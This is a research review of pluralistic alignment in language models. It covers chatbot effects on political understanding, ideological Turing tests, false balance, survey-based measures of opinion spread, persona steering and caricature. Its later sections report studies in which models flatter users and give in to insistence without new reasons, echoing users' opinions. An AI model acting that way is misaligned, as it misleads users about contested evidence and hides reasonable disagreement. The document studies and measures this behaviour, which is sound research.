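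The result is weak evidence for wider answers. The chatbot argued for the middle position, so a person who wanted to end all aid heard why it should continue, but not necessarily why anyone would increase it. Walter also told the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion. That may have lowered their understanding of others, which would make the persuasive chatbot look better by comparison. Participants trusted and enjoyed the persuasive chatbot less but reported learning more new information from it. Trust, the main outcome in the Infobot studies, is therefore a poor measure of learning.

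In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared hearing the other side's arguments with having to produce them. They asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own position on issues such as voting by mail. In the study, 469 participants argued with a chatbot that opposed whichever side they were presenting, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Participants then rated their cognitive empathy, meaning how far they had taken the other side's perspective.

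Among people who argued for their own position, those who used a chatbot reported 0.74 standard deviations more empathy than those who wrote essays. Among people who argued against their own position, those who used a chatbot reported 0.53 standard deviations less empathy than the essay writers. A likely reason is that the chatbot gave the first group opposing arguments but defended the second group's existing opinions while they were trying to argue against them. A cooperative tone reduced the problem, as people in the second group who discussed the issue with the chatbot reported 0.27 standard deviations more empathy than those who debated with it.

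The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the 58 essay writers were split between the two tasks. It is also unclear how long the effects last. Over the following two weeks, people who had argued against their own position with a chatbot gained 0.17 standard deviations on a scale of general perspective-taking, but Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis. By the end of a second session, neither group's score differed significantly from its starting level.

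*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which tone also mattered. Participants discussed the issue on which they held their most extreme view, except for a control group that talked to a chatbot about firefighters. Some talked to a chatbot that argued firmly against them. Others talked to a receptive chatbot, which also argued against them but hedged its claims and acknowledged their points. One version of the receptive chatbot also asked questions to show that it was listening.

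In the first experiment, people's feelings towards those who disagreed with them improved by 0.55 standard deviations more with the receptive chatbot than with the firm one. The version that asked questions also led to greater intellectual humility, which Hruschka and Appel measured by how much people agreed with statements such as that they were open to new information that might change their view. The changes in humility were probably modest, since the average across all groups in the second experiment rose from 4.22 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale. The firm chatbot moderated opinions about as much as the receptive one, so a friendlier tone seems to have affected how people felt about disagreement more than how much the arguments changed their opinions.

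People can be open to new information, or feel close to their opponents, without accurately understanding what those opponents think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found that after people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them while posing as a member of the other party, they saw that party's views as less distant from their own. The effect had disappeared a month later. Seeing less distance improves understanding only for people who had overestimated the distance.

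### Asking readers to state the other side's case

All of these measures rely on self-ratings. Someone who has read that "businesses have concerns" about car-free streets may feel they understand shopkeepers without being able to say what those concerns are.

According to the EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 to check whether a person understands opposing views well enough to state them as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human.

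One way researchers have scored the test is by whether judges can spot impostors. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats and Republicans read statements presented as coming from their own party, some of which members of the other party had written. Neither group could tell the real statements from the fake ones.

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, 2025) instead tested whether people could argue for an opposing view in a way its holders would accept. The study recruited 1,200 people from opposite sides of three contentious issues in Britain and asked them for reasons for and against their own position. People on the other side then rated the reasons. Participants passed if opponents agreed with their argument for the opposing view at least as much as with arguments from people who held it.

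Acceptance by the judges is closer to what the student needs than escaping detection, because an impostor might do that by repeating the other party's slogans without knowing the reasoning behind them. But a bland argument might win agreement because it contains little to reject. Judges should therefore say how far they agree with a statement and whether it leaves out a reason that matters to them.

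People may already be fairly good at describing opposing views. Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, reports that participants in Brand's study generally did this well. If most readers can do it before they see an answer, even an excellent answer can add little. There may be more room for improvement on unfamiliar questions, such as a local dispute over streets, or among people who describe opposing views poorly.

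Lack of information may not be the only reason people fail the test. Econlib (2013) describes a 1972 forerunner of the test by Dawes and colleagues, who considered two explanations for why people exaggerate their opponents' positions. Moderate positions may be harder to take in, or people may exaggerate because it makes opposing arguments easier to dismiss. A wider answer could help with the first by spelling out the moderate positions, but it would help less with the second unless readers had some reason to be accurate.

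None of the chatbot experiments above used a test like this, although Zhu and colleagues came close. Some of their participants wrote arguments for the side they rejected, but no one on that side rated the arguments. The participants rated their own empathy instead.

### False balance

Giving more room to opposing views can also mislead readers. Infobot offered as many headlines against climate action as for it, although scientists do not seriously dispute that humans are changing the climate. Dubey told Dolan that balance on such an issue "is not a neutral act in itself", because it can make a fringe view look as well supported as the scientific consensus. A reader might learn what climate sceptics believe but end up understanding the evidence less well.

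The measures of range described above don't prevent this. If enough Reddit users repeat a mistaken belief about economics, an answer has to express it to get a perfect PluralEval score. Similarly, under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a view can count as reasonable through public support alone, so the claim that climate change is a hoax might qualify in some countries.

A common reply is that the number of views in an answer should depend on the evidence for factual questions and on the range of opinion for questions of value. Many disputes involve both, including those over car-free streets. How much traffic these streets push onto neighbouring roads is a factual question, so an answer should present several estimates only if the studies disagree. Whether quieter streets are worth longer journeys is a question of value, so the answer should include every camp's position.

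Following the evidence can mean giving more than one answer. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu argue that some factual questions have several legitimate answers, depending on which authorities a person recognises. They collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database, and found that none of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. Developers who worry only about false balance could make models more likely to present disputed claims as settled.

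The reply also limits understanding, because a reader who never sees the sceptics' case will be unprepared to talk to a sceptic. An answer can describe what people believe without suggesting that the evidence supports it. But if it rebuts every sentence, it becomes the kind of teacher's summary that Mill distrusted. It may be better to set out the sceptics' reasons in terms they would accept, and then explain separately what the evidence shows. An experiment could test whether readers remember both parts.

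### A trial of wider answers

To show that a wider answer improves understanding, researchers would have to assign people at random to different texts and then test their understanding. The following four groups would distinguish between the most likely explanations.

| What participants read | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An answer that argues for one camp | The main comparison |
| An equally long answer with a section on each camp | Shows the effect of range without extra length |
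| Cases for each camp by people who belong to it | Shows whether AI summaries do as well as real advocates |
| A text on an unrelated topic | Shows what people already knew |

The researchers would record which camp each participant belongs to. After reading, participants would write the best case for each camp they reject, without looking back at the text. Members of those camps would then rate these statements, mixed with others written by their own side, without knowing who wrote which.

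Readers could do well on the test by repeating phrases from the answer, so it should include a new situation. For example, participants might have to explain what each camp would think of closing the streets to cars only on Sundays. Someone who has understood the worry about deliveries can work out that a Sunday closure makes that worry less serious.

Some participants should take the test immediately after reading and others a month later, since the effects that Kim and colleagues found mostly disappeared within a month. Testing the same people before and after reading could distort the result, because writing the opposing case may change how they think. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) describes an experiment that uses this exercise to change how participants think and rewards those who convince a judge. Similar rewards in a trial of AI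 answers would give participants a reason to describe opposing views accurately.

Such a trial is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 393 people in each, or 1,572 in all four. Testing half of the people later would require twice as many participants for the same precision at each time. If 1,572 people each wrote two statements, and five members of the relevant camp rated each one, the trial would need 15,720 ratings, plus those for the genuine statements. Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected almost 29,000 ratings for OvertonBench. The trial should cover a dozen or more questions, so that the result does not depend on one well-written answer.

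Researchers could also ask participants to rate their own understanding, as in Walter's experiment, and check whether the ratings match their test performance. If they varied the coverage of the wider answers, they could check whether people who read answers with higher PluralEval scores do better on the test, which would show whether PluralEval can substitute for testing readers.

On questions with a factual part, participants should also estimate how strongly the evidence supports each claim. The wider answer would succeed if opponents accepted its readers' statements of the opposing view more often than those from readers of the one-sided answer, and if its readers judged the evidence at least as accurately. If the statements improved but judgments of the evidence got worse, the wider answer would have created false balance.

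## Matching the spread of opinion in a population

Distributional pluralism concerns the spread of a model's answers rather than the contents of any single answer. Researchers can test it by asking a model questions from existing opinion surveys and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread among the people who took the surveys.

### Opinion surveys as a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, one of two datasets from that year that established the method. OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, with results for 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the nine models tested differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse, and one model trained this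 way gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. All the models matched some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 and over.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, but the model tested in the paper gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

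Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against simply optimising for OpinionQA, because an exact match with the US public may not be desirable. Later researchers still used similar data to rank models.

### What the distance leaves out

Many of the newer benchmarks use total variation distance:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

where *P*(*y*) is the share of people who choose answer *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the model's share. The result is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two to match. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

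A model can omit a view and still have a small distance, as Wu and Bodhwani show with an invented example. In it, 70% of a city's residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 20% want exemptions and 10% want to keep current access, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, but the model omits the view of one resident in ten. A model that predicted 60%, 25% and 15% would have the same distance and include all three views. Anyone who cares about minority views therefore has to check separately for answers that the model never gives.

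Errors in different groups can also cancel out. In the earlier example, the model swapped two equal-sized groups' levels of support, 80% and 20%. The distance is 0 for the whole population but ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 within each group, so researchers would notice the error only if they looked at each group separately.

Total variation also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a survey says they trust the council "a great deal", the first answer on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the second answer, "a fair amount", and one that always gives the last, "not at all", both have a distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by counting how many steps each answer would have to move to match the survey. Their score, which is 1 for a perfect match, would be 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

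Finally, a distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and compared each model with a uniform guess, which treats every answer as equally popular. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 59 questions about the economy. Its average distance was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess, a reduction of nearly half.

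Uniform guessing may also explain an odd result in *Speak vs. Know* by Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026). They ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's opinions there matched the percentages that one model stated. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, and models tend to state fairly even percentages. That evenness alone could produce a high score, though Liu and colleagues do not rule out a real similarity.

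### Three ways to read a model's opinions

Researchers can measure a model's spread of answers by reading the probability it assigns to each option letter, sampling many answers, or asking it what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared all three methods. They asked models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Democrats, and measured how far the results were from those groups' real answers. GPT-4's average distance was 0.229 for stated percentages, 0.278 for a run of 30 sampled answers, and 0.550 for option probabilities. A uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did clearly better than a uniform guess with the first two methods and much worse with the third. The sampled figure slightly understates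 the model's ability, because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would differ from it by about 0.115 by chance.

A test with a biased coin shows that missing information is not the only cause. Meister and colleagues told models how likely the coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

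The percentages a model states can differ from its option probabilities, because stating percentages is a factual task about other people, while option probabilities reflect which answer the model would pick. For example, a model can correctly report that 30% of residents want exemptions and still choose broad expansion every time. When Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer for a given country, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the most probable option on 37% of questions.

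They propose a weighted average of the two sets of figures. Across six models, this raised agreement with the model's most probable answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from human opinion grew only from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model better but doesn't change the answers it gives.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that some evaluations sample only one answer or always take the most probable one, and often leave out such details. Always taking the most probable answer hides any spread. If a model favoured broad expansion with a probability of 51%, the test would record that probability as 100%.

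Sampled answers are the most direct evidence for a claim about distributional pluralism, because they are what users receive. Stated percentages can serve a different purpose. If they are accurate, a model could report them alongside the arguments, so that readers learn both what each camp thinks and how large it is.

### Whether training narrows the spread

Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts that preference training will exaggerate majorities. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured what training does in practice by comparing three models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For the sampled answers, models replied to an interviewer in their own words, and an LLM judge matched each reply to a survey option. The table gives the average distance from people's answers, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 0.271.

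| Model | Sampled, before | Sampled, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Training made the sampled answers much worse in all three cases but improved the stated percentages in two. Before training, the models showed about 70% of the real difference between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. After training, they showed roughly twice the real difference, which suggests stereotyping. The untrained models also did poorly at the task. Their distances were close to that of a uniform guess, although they usually put their answers near the right part of the scale.

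Hu and colleagues found that the effect of training depends on how much people disagree. Across 13 pairs of models, training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where opinion was most evenly divided. But they took the untrained models' predictions from option probabilities and the trained models' predictions from percentages in their written answers, so some of the difference may come from the change in method. Grief-Albert and colleagues used the same methods before and after training, which makes their comparison more convincing, though it covers only one survey.

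Other training stages besides preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, which has a published copy from after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of its variety in the first stage, when it learned to imitate examples written by two other models. A version that imitated a wider range of sources lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both versions ended with just over a third of the original variety. Models that skipped these two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

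Some of this loss is desirable, because training removes wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues attributed only 38% of the lost variety to narrowing among correct answers on a set of programming tasks, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. They could not make the same calculation for questions about values, because those have no correct answers. The reasoning model lost 78% of its variety on one dataset of such questions. The measure may also miss differences of opinion. The model's answers on that dataset became similar overall but still often contradicted one another, and the researchers could not tell whether this was pluralism or confusion.

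Another part of the loss occurs because single answers start to present several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after its training as an assistant, with five samples per question. Before this training, most answers said either yes or no. Afterwards, most presented both sides, and answers were about eleven times as long. Distributional pluralism fell because the samples became more alike, but Overton pluralism rose because individual answers contained more views.

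A survey benchmark would miss this gain because it makes the model pick one option. A chatbot that always explains all three positions on car-free streets, but picks broad expansion whenever it has to choose, would look extremely narrow. Still, Lake and colleagues' result doesn't account for all the missing views. They tested a small, old model and used GPT-4 to judge whether an answer covered both sides, but didn't check how well it presented them. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether single answers from later models represented their views, the answers covered only about two in five opinion groups.

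*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) introduces a measure for open-ended writing that needs no list of positions. Software represents each text as a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. A model covers a human text if at least one of the model's texts lies within a set distance of it. A second sample of human texts, equal in size to the model's, shows how much coverage to expect.

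They tested five open models on uses for common objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. The models' average coverage was 0.35, 0.39 and 0.47, compared with about 0.89 for people on each task. The models mostly missed unusual texts, such as fan fiction with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Sampling more randomly raised coverage of object uses from 0.21 to 0.50, but more of the answers then fell outside the human range.

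Yang and colleagues describe this as a framework for distributional pluralism, but it is closer to measuring coverage than to matching frequencies, because a model needs to reach a text only once to cover it, however common that kind of text is among people. They also did not test versions of the models from before they were trained as assistants, so the results show a narrow range but not what caused it.

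### What matching is good for

Researchers who simulate surveys can use a model's stated percentages if they only need an estimate of public opinion, but they have to use sampled answers if they need realistic interviews. Both uses require checks against real people, partly because survey data goes out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for example, compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with opinions from 2019. Hu and colleagues advise against using simulations where errors could cause harm, and add that replacing participants with models can take away a marginalised group's chance to shape decisions.

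Matching does little for someone who wants to understand a dispute. If a chatbot backs the three positions on car-free streets 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a student who asks five separate times has only a 51% chance of hearing all three. Matched answers would avoid pushing the whole city in one direction, but each undecided voter could still hear a one-sided case.

Matching also gives the public no influence. If residents changed their minds about car-free streets, the chatbot's answers would stay the same until its developer decided to update them. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method in which the developer sets a target for how often each position should appear, and the model learns to give good answers while staying close to it. In their experiments, the method moved the model's positions closer to the target. A developer could base the target on a survey, but the respondents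 would have no say in that decision.

### Letting the public shape a model

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. They used Polis, the discussion platform whose grouping method OvertonBench later adapted. They turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a written list of principles that guides training. They then compared a model trained on this constitution with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

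The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. The two models reflected similar political views on OpinionQA. Public influence over the rules therefore changed the model's behaviour without bringing its opinions noticeably closer to the public's.

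Selecting principles with broad support disadvantages small groups. A shopkeeper could propose that answers always mention who bears the costs of a policy, but the rule would be adopted only if people with other views supported it too. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a collective constitution may not preserve the full range of disagreement.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used people's judgments of particular answers. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. They rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them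 as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The team then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 3.4 percentage points lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 5 points higher than training on conservatives', and scores were higher by a similar amount after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The choice of raters had a measurable but small effect. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably, so a model trained on women's ratings doesn't represent a single view shared by all women.

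How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each answer, and about six times as much as training only on answers whose raters all agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But training on the average rating for each answer, which also removes the disagreement, achieved 95% of the reduction that training on every rating did. The benefit may therefore come from counting minority ratings rather than from preserving disagreement. The amount of data could also matter, since few answers had raters who all agreed.

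Participants in this study had narrower influence than those who wrote the constitution. They could rate how toxic an answer was, but the researchers had chosen the prompts and the five qualities. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but if men and women differ over what counts as toxic, a single score can't reflect both standards equally. Researchers could test whether the ratings gave each group influence by asking new members of every group to rate the trained models' answers, then checking whether they prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

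## Models that adopt a requested viewpoint, and models that give in

Steerable pluralism lets the person asking choose whose views shape the answer, whereas a developer who trains a model on one group's ratings makes that choice for every user. The shopkeeper can request the best case for keeping current access, and the student can request each camp's case in turn. This can go wrong if the model answers with a stereotype of shopkeepers, or if it adopts a user's view without being asked.

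### Two ways to build a steerable model

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a large language model draws on comments from smaller ones. The team trained six small models on news and social media posts from the political left, centre and right. When a user requests a viewpoint, each small model comments on the question. The large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested viewpoint and bases its answer on it. If none of the small models represents a particular community, developers can train another and add it without retraining the large model.

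The team asked the system to answer OpinionQA's survey questions as a member of a given group, and counted how often its most probable answer matched the group's most common one. Adding the community models raised this share from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT and from 44.8% to 50.8% for Llama 2. For political parties, where the community models' training was most relevant, it rose from about 45% to 54% for both models.

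Counting only the most common answer ignores everyone who answered differently. The main model can also drop what the community models contribute, so giving a neglected community its own model may not get its views into the final answers. On average, only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answers, and a third of the sentences in those answers came from the main model alone.

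In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model for both steerability and variety. They collected more than 90 tasks in which people differ or many answers are valid. Each training example is a description followed by a series of answers in random order, such as one person's replies to a survey. The model learns to predict each answer in turn. It has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a person might say. It then learns to adjust its predictions as each further answer reveals more about the person.

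Ordinary assistant training tends to weaken this ability. It made predictions significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. The table compares three versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks left out of Spectrum Tuning. The first two rows cover individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values.

| Measure | No further training | Ordinary assistant training | Spectrum Tuning |
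|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of a person's answers | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Average error in the model's confidence | 1.5 points | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Divergence from national opinion (0 is a perfect match) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |

Spectrum Tuning hardly improved the model's best guesses, but it made the model's confidence much more realistic. This matters for steering because an overconfident model assigns someone a firm opinion based on a weak clue. Tuning also increased variety. In 100 attempts at tasks with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma averaged about 40 different valid answers, while neither of the other versions averaged more than about six.

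Sorensen (2025) notes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that the experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters and that the tuned models are not designed for chat. These models also follow any description regardless of its content, so developers would have to add their own limits. A model that predicts which option a shopkeeper will choose may still argue the shopkeeper's case badly.

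### Moving towards a group, or only away from the default

A steered answer can differ greatly from the model's usual one and still misrepresent the group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare both answers with what members of the group really say, for which surveys can supply the data:

Δ = *D*(default answers, group's answers) − *D*(steered answers, group's answers)

where *D* is a distance, such as total variation. Steering has helped only if Δ is positive. Suppose that 30% of shopkeepers want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 40% want to keep current access. The table shows two ways a model might respond when a user asks it to answer as a shopkeeper.

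| Model's answers | Broad / exemptions / current access | Change from default | Distance from shopkeepers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80 / 15 / 5 | | 0.50 | |
| Stereotype | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Faithful | 25 / 35 / 40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The stereotype changes the answers most but brings them no closer to those of real shopkeepers. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that steering works when the request is worded differently, and that it barely affects answers to questions on which groups agree. For example, if shopkeepers like benches as much as everyone else does, asking a model to answer as a shopkeeper should not make it object to benches.

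Simple descriptions of people often fail such tests. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues gave two small open models up to eight facts about real American respondents, such as age, occupation and religion (*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, 2026). In more than 70,000 comparisons with the respondents' own answers, the descriptions did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The errors were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

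*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an average gap of 29 percentage points between simulated citizens and the real demographic groups they represented. On one environmental question, simulated people aged 60 and over were the least supportive group, at 32%. In the survey, 53% of real people that age were in favour, compared with 49% of those aged 19 to 29.

More detailed information about people can help models simulate them. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) used life stories, often more than 20,000 tokens long, which brought simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to real ones than the other methods tested did. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), detailed profiles also improved most measures of fidelity, although exact matches with people's answers increased less.

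Recognising a group is easier for a model than predicting its choices. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of about four comments each community preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o could identify which community had produced a pattern of votes 84% of the time, but it picked the preferred comment only 39% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because Reddit users also upvote comments for being funny or early. Models did worse on small communities, which are also the most likely to lack a voice elsewhere.

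### How caricature arises

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) counts a simulation as a caricature if it is recognisably different from a default answer and exaggerates the traits associated with the persona. GPT-4 was especially likely to caricature political and marginalised groups.

One likely cause is that a group's label suggests the views that set the group apart, which may not be the views most of its members hold. If 40% of shopkeepers and 20% of all residents want to keep current access, that position is distinctive of shopkeepers even though most of them don't hold it. Preference training can then make a model give its most likely answer almost every time. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, even more than people do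 when they guess what each party thinks.

Adding detail to a prompt can make a model understate differences between countries that it would otherwise exaggerate. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences between simulated countries as a percentage of the real differences. When the prompt named only a country, the figure was between 184% and 501%. With detailed invented personas, it fell to between 14% and 59%. The personas' traits came from a list that took no account of the country, which may partly explain why the differences shrank.

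Standard distance measures usually ranked the detailed personas best, because flattening the differences between groups adds little to the distance. When Chae and colleagues moved real national answers 20% of the way towards the international average, 38% of the measured difference between countries disappeared, but the distance grew by only 0.5% of a typical model's error. Evaluators therefore need to check the size and direction of the differences between groups, as well as Δ for each group. Direction matters because two countries could swap opinions without changing the total difference.

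### When a model agrees with everyone

People often reveal their views without asking a model to adopt them, and a sycophantic model agrees anyway. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a failure of pluralism as well as of truthfulness, even on questions with no correct answer, because each user sees only their own view.

*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which five chatbots were given 333 opinions adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Some of this agreement may not have been sycophancy, because a chatbot might have leaned towards an opinion before the user expressed it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and varying only the user's stance.

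How often a model agrees sycophantically also depends on the wording around the user's opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a rate of 93% for one model with a casual prompt and 5% with a neutral one. A rate measured with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats users in general.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three behaviours that would keep disagreement visible:

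- **Scoping** means marking a view as partial, for example by saying that it looks at the streets from the standpoint of air quality.
- **Signalling** means naming the other reasonable views or the evidence that conflict with what the user said.
- **Repair** means changing position because of new evidence, a new argument or a value not yet considered, and not because the user is insistent or annoyed.

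Their Pluralistic Repair Score applies to replies that follow pressure, when a user has made a contested claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. It is the average over these replies of

*S* × *G* × *R*

where *S* is 1 if the reply scopes its view and *G* is 1 if it signals the conflict; otherwise each is 0. *R* is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or revises it for a good reason. It is 0.5 if the reasons are mixed with deference, and 0 if the model gives in or merely repeats itself.

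Suppose a chatbot tells the undecided voter that the evidence on local trade is mixed, and the voter replies that broad expansion is obviously right. If the chatbot then calls expansion the best option, it scores 0. To score 1, it could say that expansion makes sense if clean air is the top priority, but that shopkeepers worry about deliveries and the voter hasn't answered that worry. The formula multiplies the three parts, so an answer that misses any one of them scores 0.

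### A small test of pressure

The researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations about topics such as health, money and relationships. They ran all 198 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o, models that are both now more than a year old. Three outside raters scored the replies.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions judged principled | 18.4% | 11.2% |
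| Revisions judged capitulation | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on disputed factual claims, at 0.34, and lowest on personal relationships, at 0.14. This is plausible, since a model can cite evidence about a factual claim but has little to support a position on someone's relationship.

The average scores are doubtful. Each conversation contains one reply to pressure, so the average cannot exceed the share of those replies that scope their view. For Sonnet 4.5, that share was 11.6%, but the reported average is 0.21. Unless the average leaves out many conversations, one of the two figures must be wrong.

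The prompts also mix requests with pressure. In one sample, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then tells the model to "just agree". A model that complies may be giving in, or it may be following an instruction, as a steerable model should. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view was sometimes reasonable.

Raters can disagree about which revisions are principled. In a pilot, their agreement about the basis for revisions was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then required a quotation from the reply as proof of a principled revision and treated unclear cases as capitulation. Agreement rose to 0.74, but the stricter rules also made it harder for a revision to count as principled.

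Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that these rules reflect their academic training and could penalise revisions that rest on lived experience or oral tradition. If the shopkeeper replies, "I've unloaded vans on this street for twenty years," one rater might count that as evidence, while another might see it as mere insistence. The researchers suggest reporting a range of scores from raters with different standards, stating whose standards apply, or choosing raters who resemble the model's users. They also advise against training directly on the score, because a model could learn to add empty phrases about disagreement or to ignore good evidence.

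### Separating requests from concessions

Steerability mainly helps to give individuals a voice and to help people make a case. The shopkeeper can get a strong statement of their own view, and a campaign can get a draft leaflet, but neither gains any influence over what the chatbot tells other residents. Steerability can also help the student understand an opposing camp, provided the chatbot makes a case that the camp would accept.

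A model hinders understanding when it treats information about the user as a request for a particular viewpoint. A shopkeeper who mentions the shop while asking about traffic might receive only the estimates that favour keeping current access, and assume there are no others. Such agreement may also be one reason some conversations with AI fail to reduce polarization. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites research that distinguishes statements about the user, which begin "I am", from role-play instructions, which begin "You are". A test can build on this distinction by varying the user's opinion and request independently.

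| What the user writes | What a good model does |
|---|---|
| A neutral question about car-free streets | Sets out the main positions and the evidence |
| The same question, with a stated opinion for or against | Gives the same positions and evidence, perhaps in a different tone |
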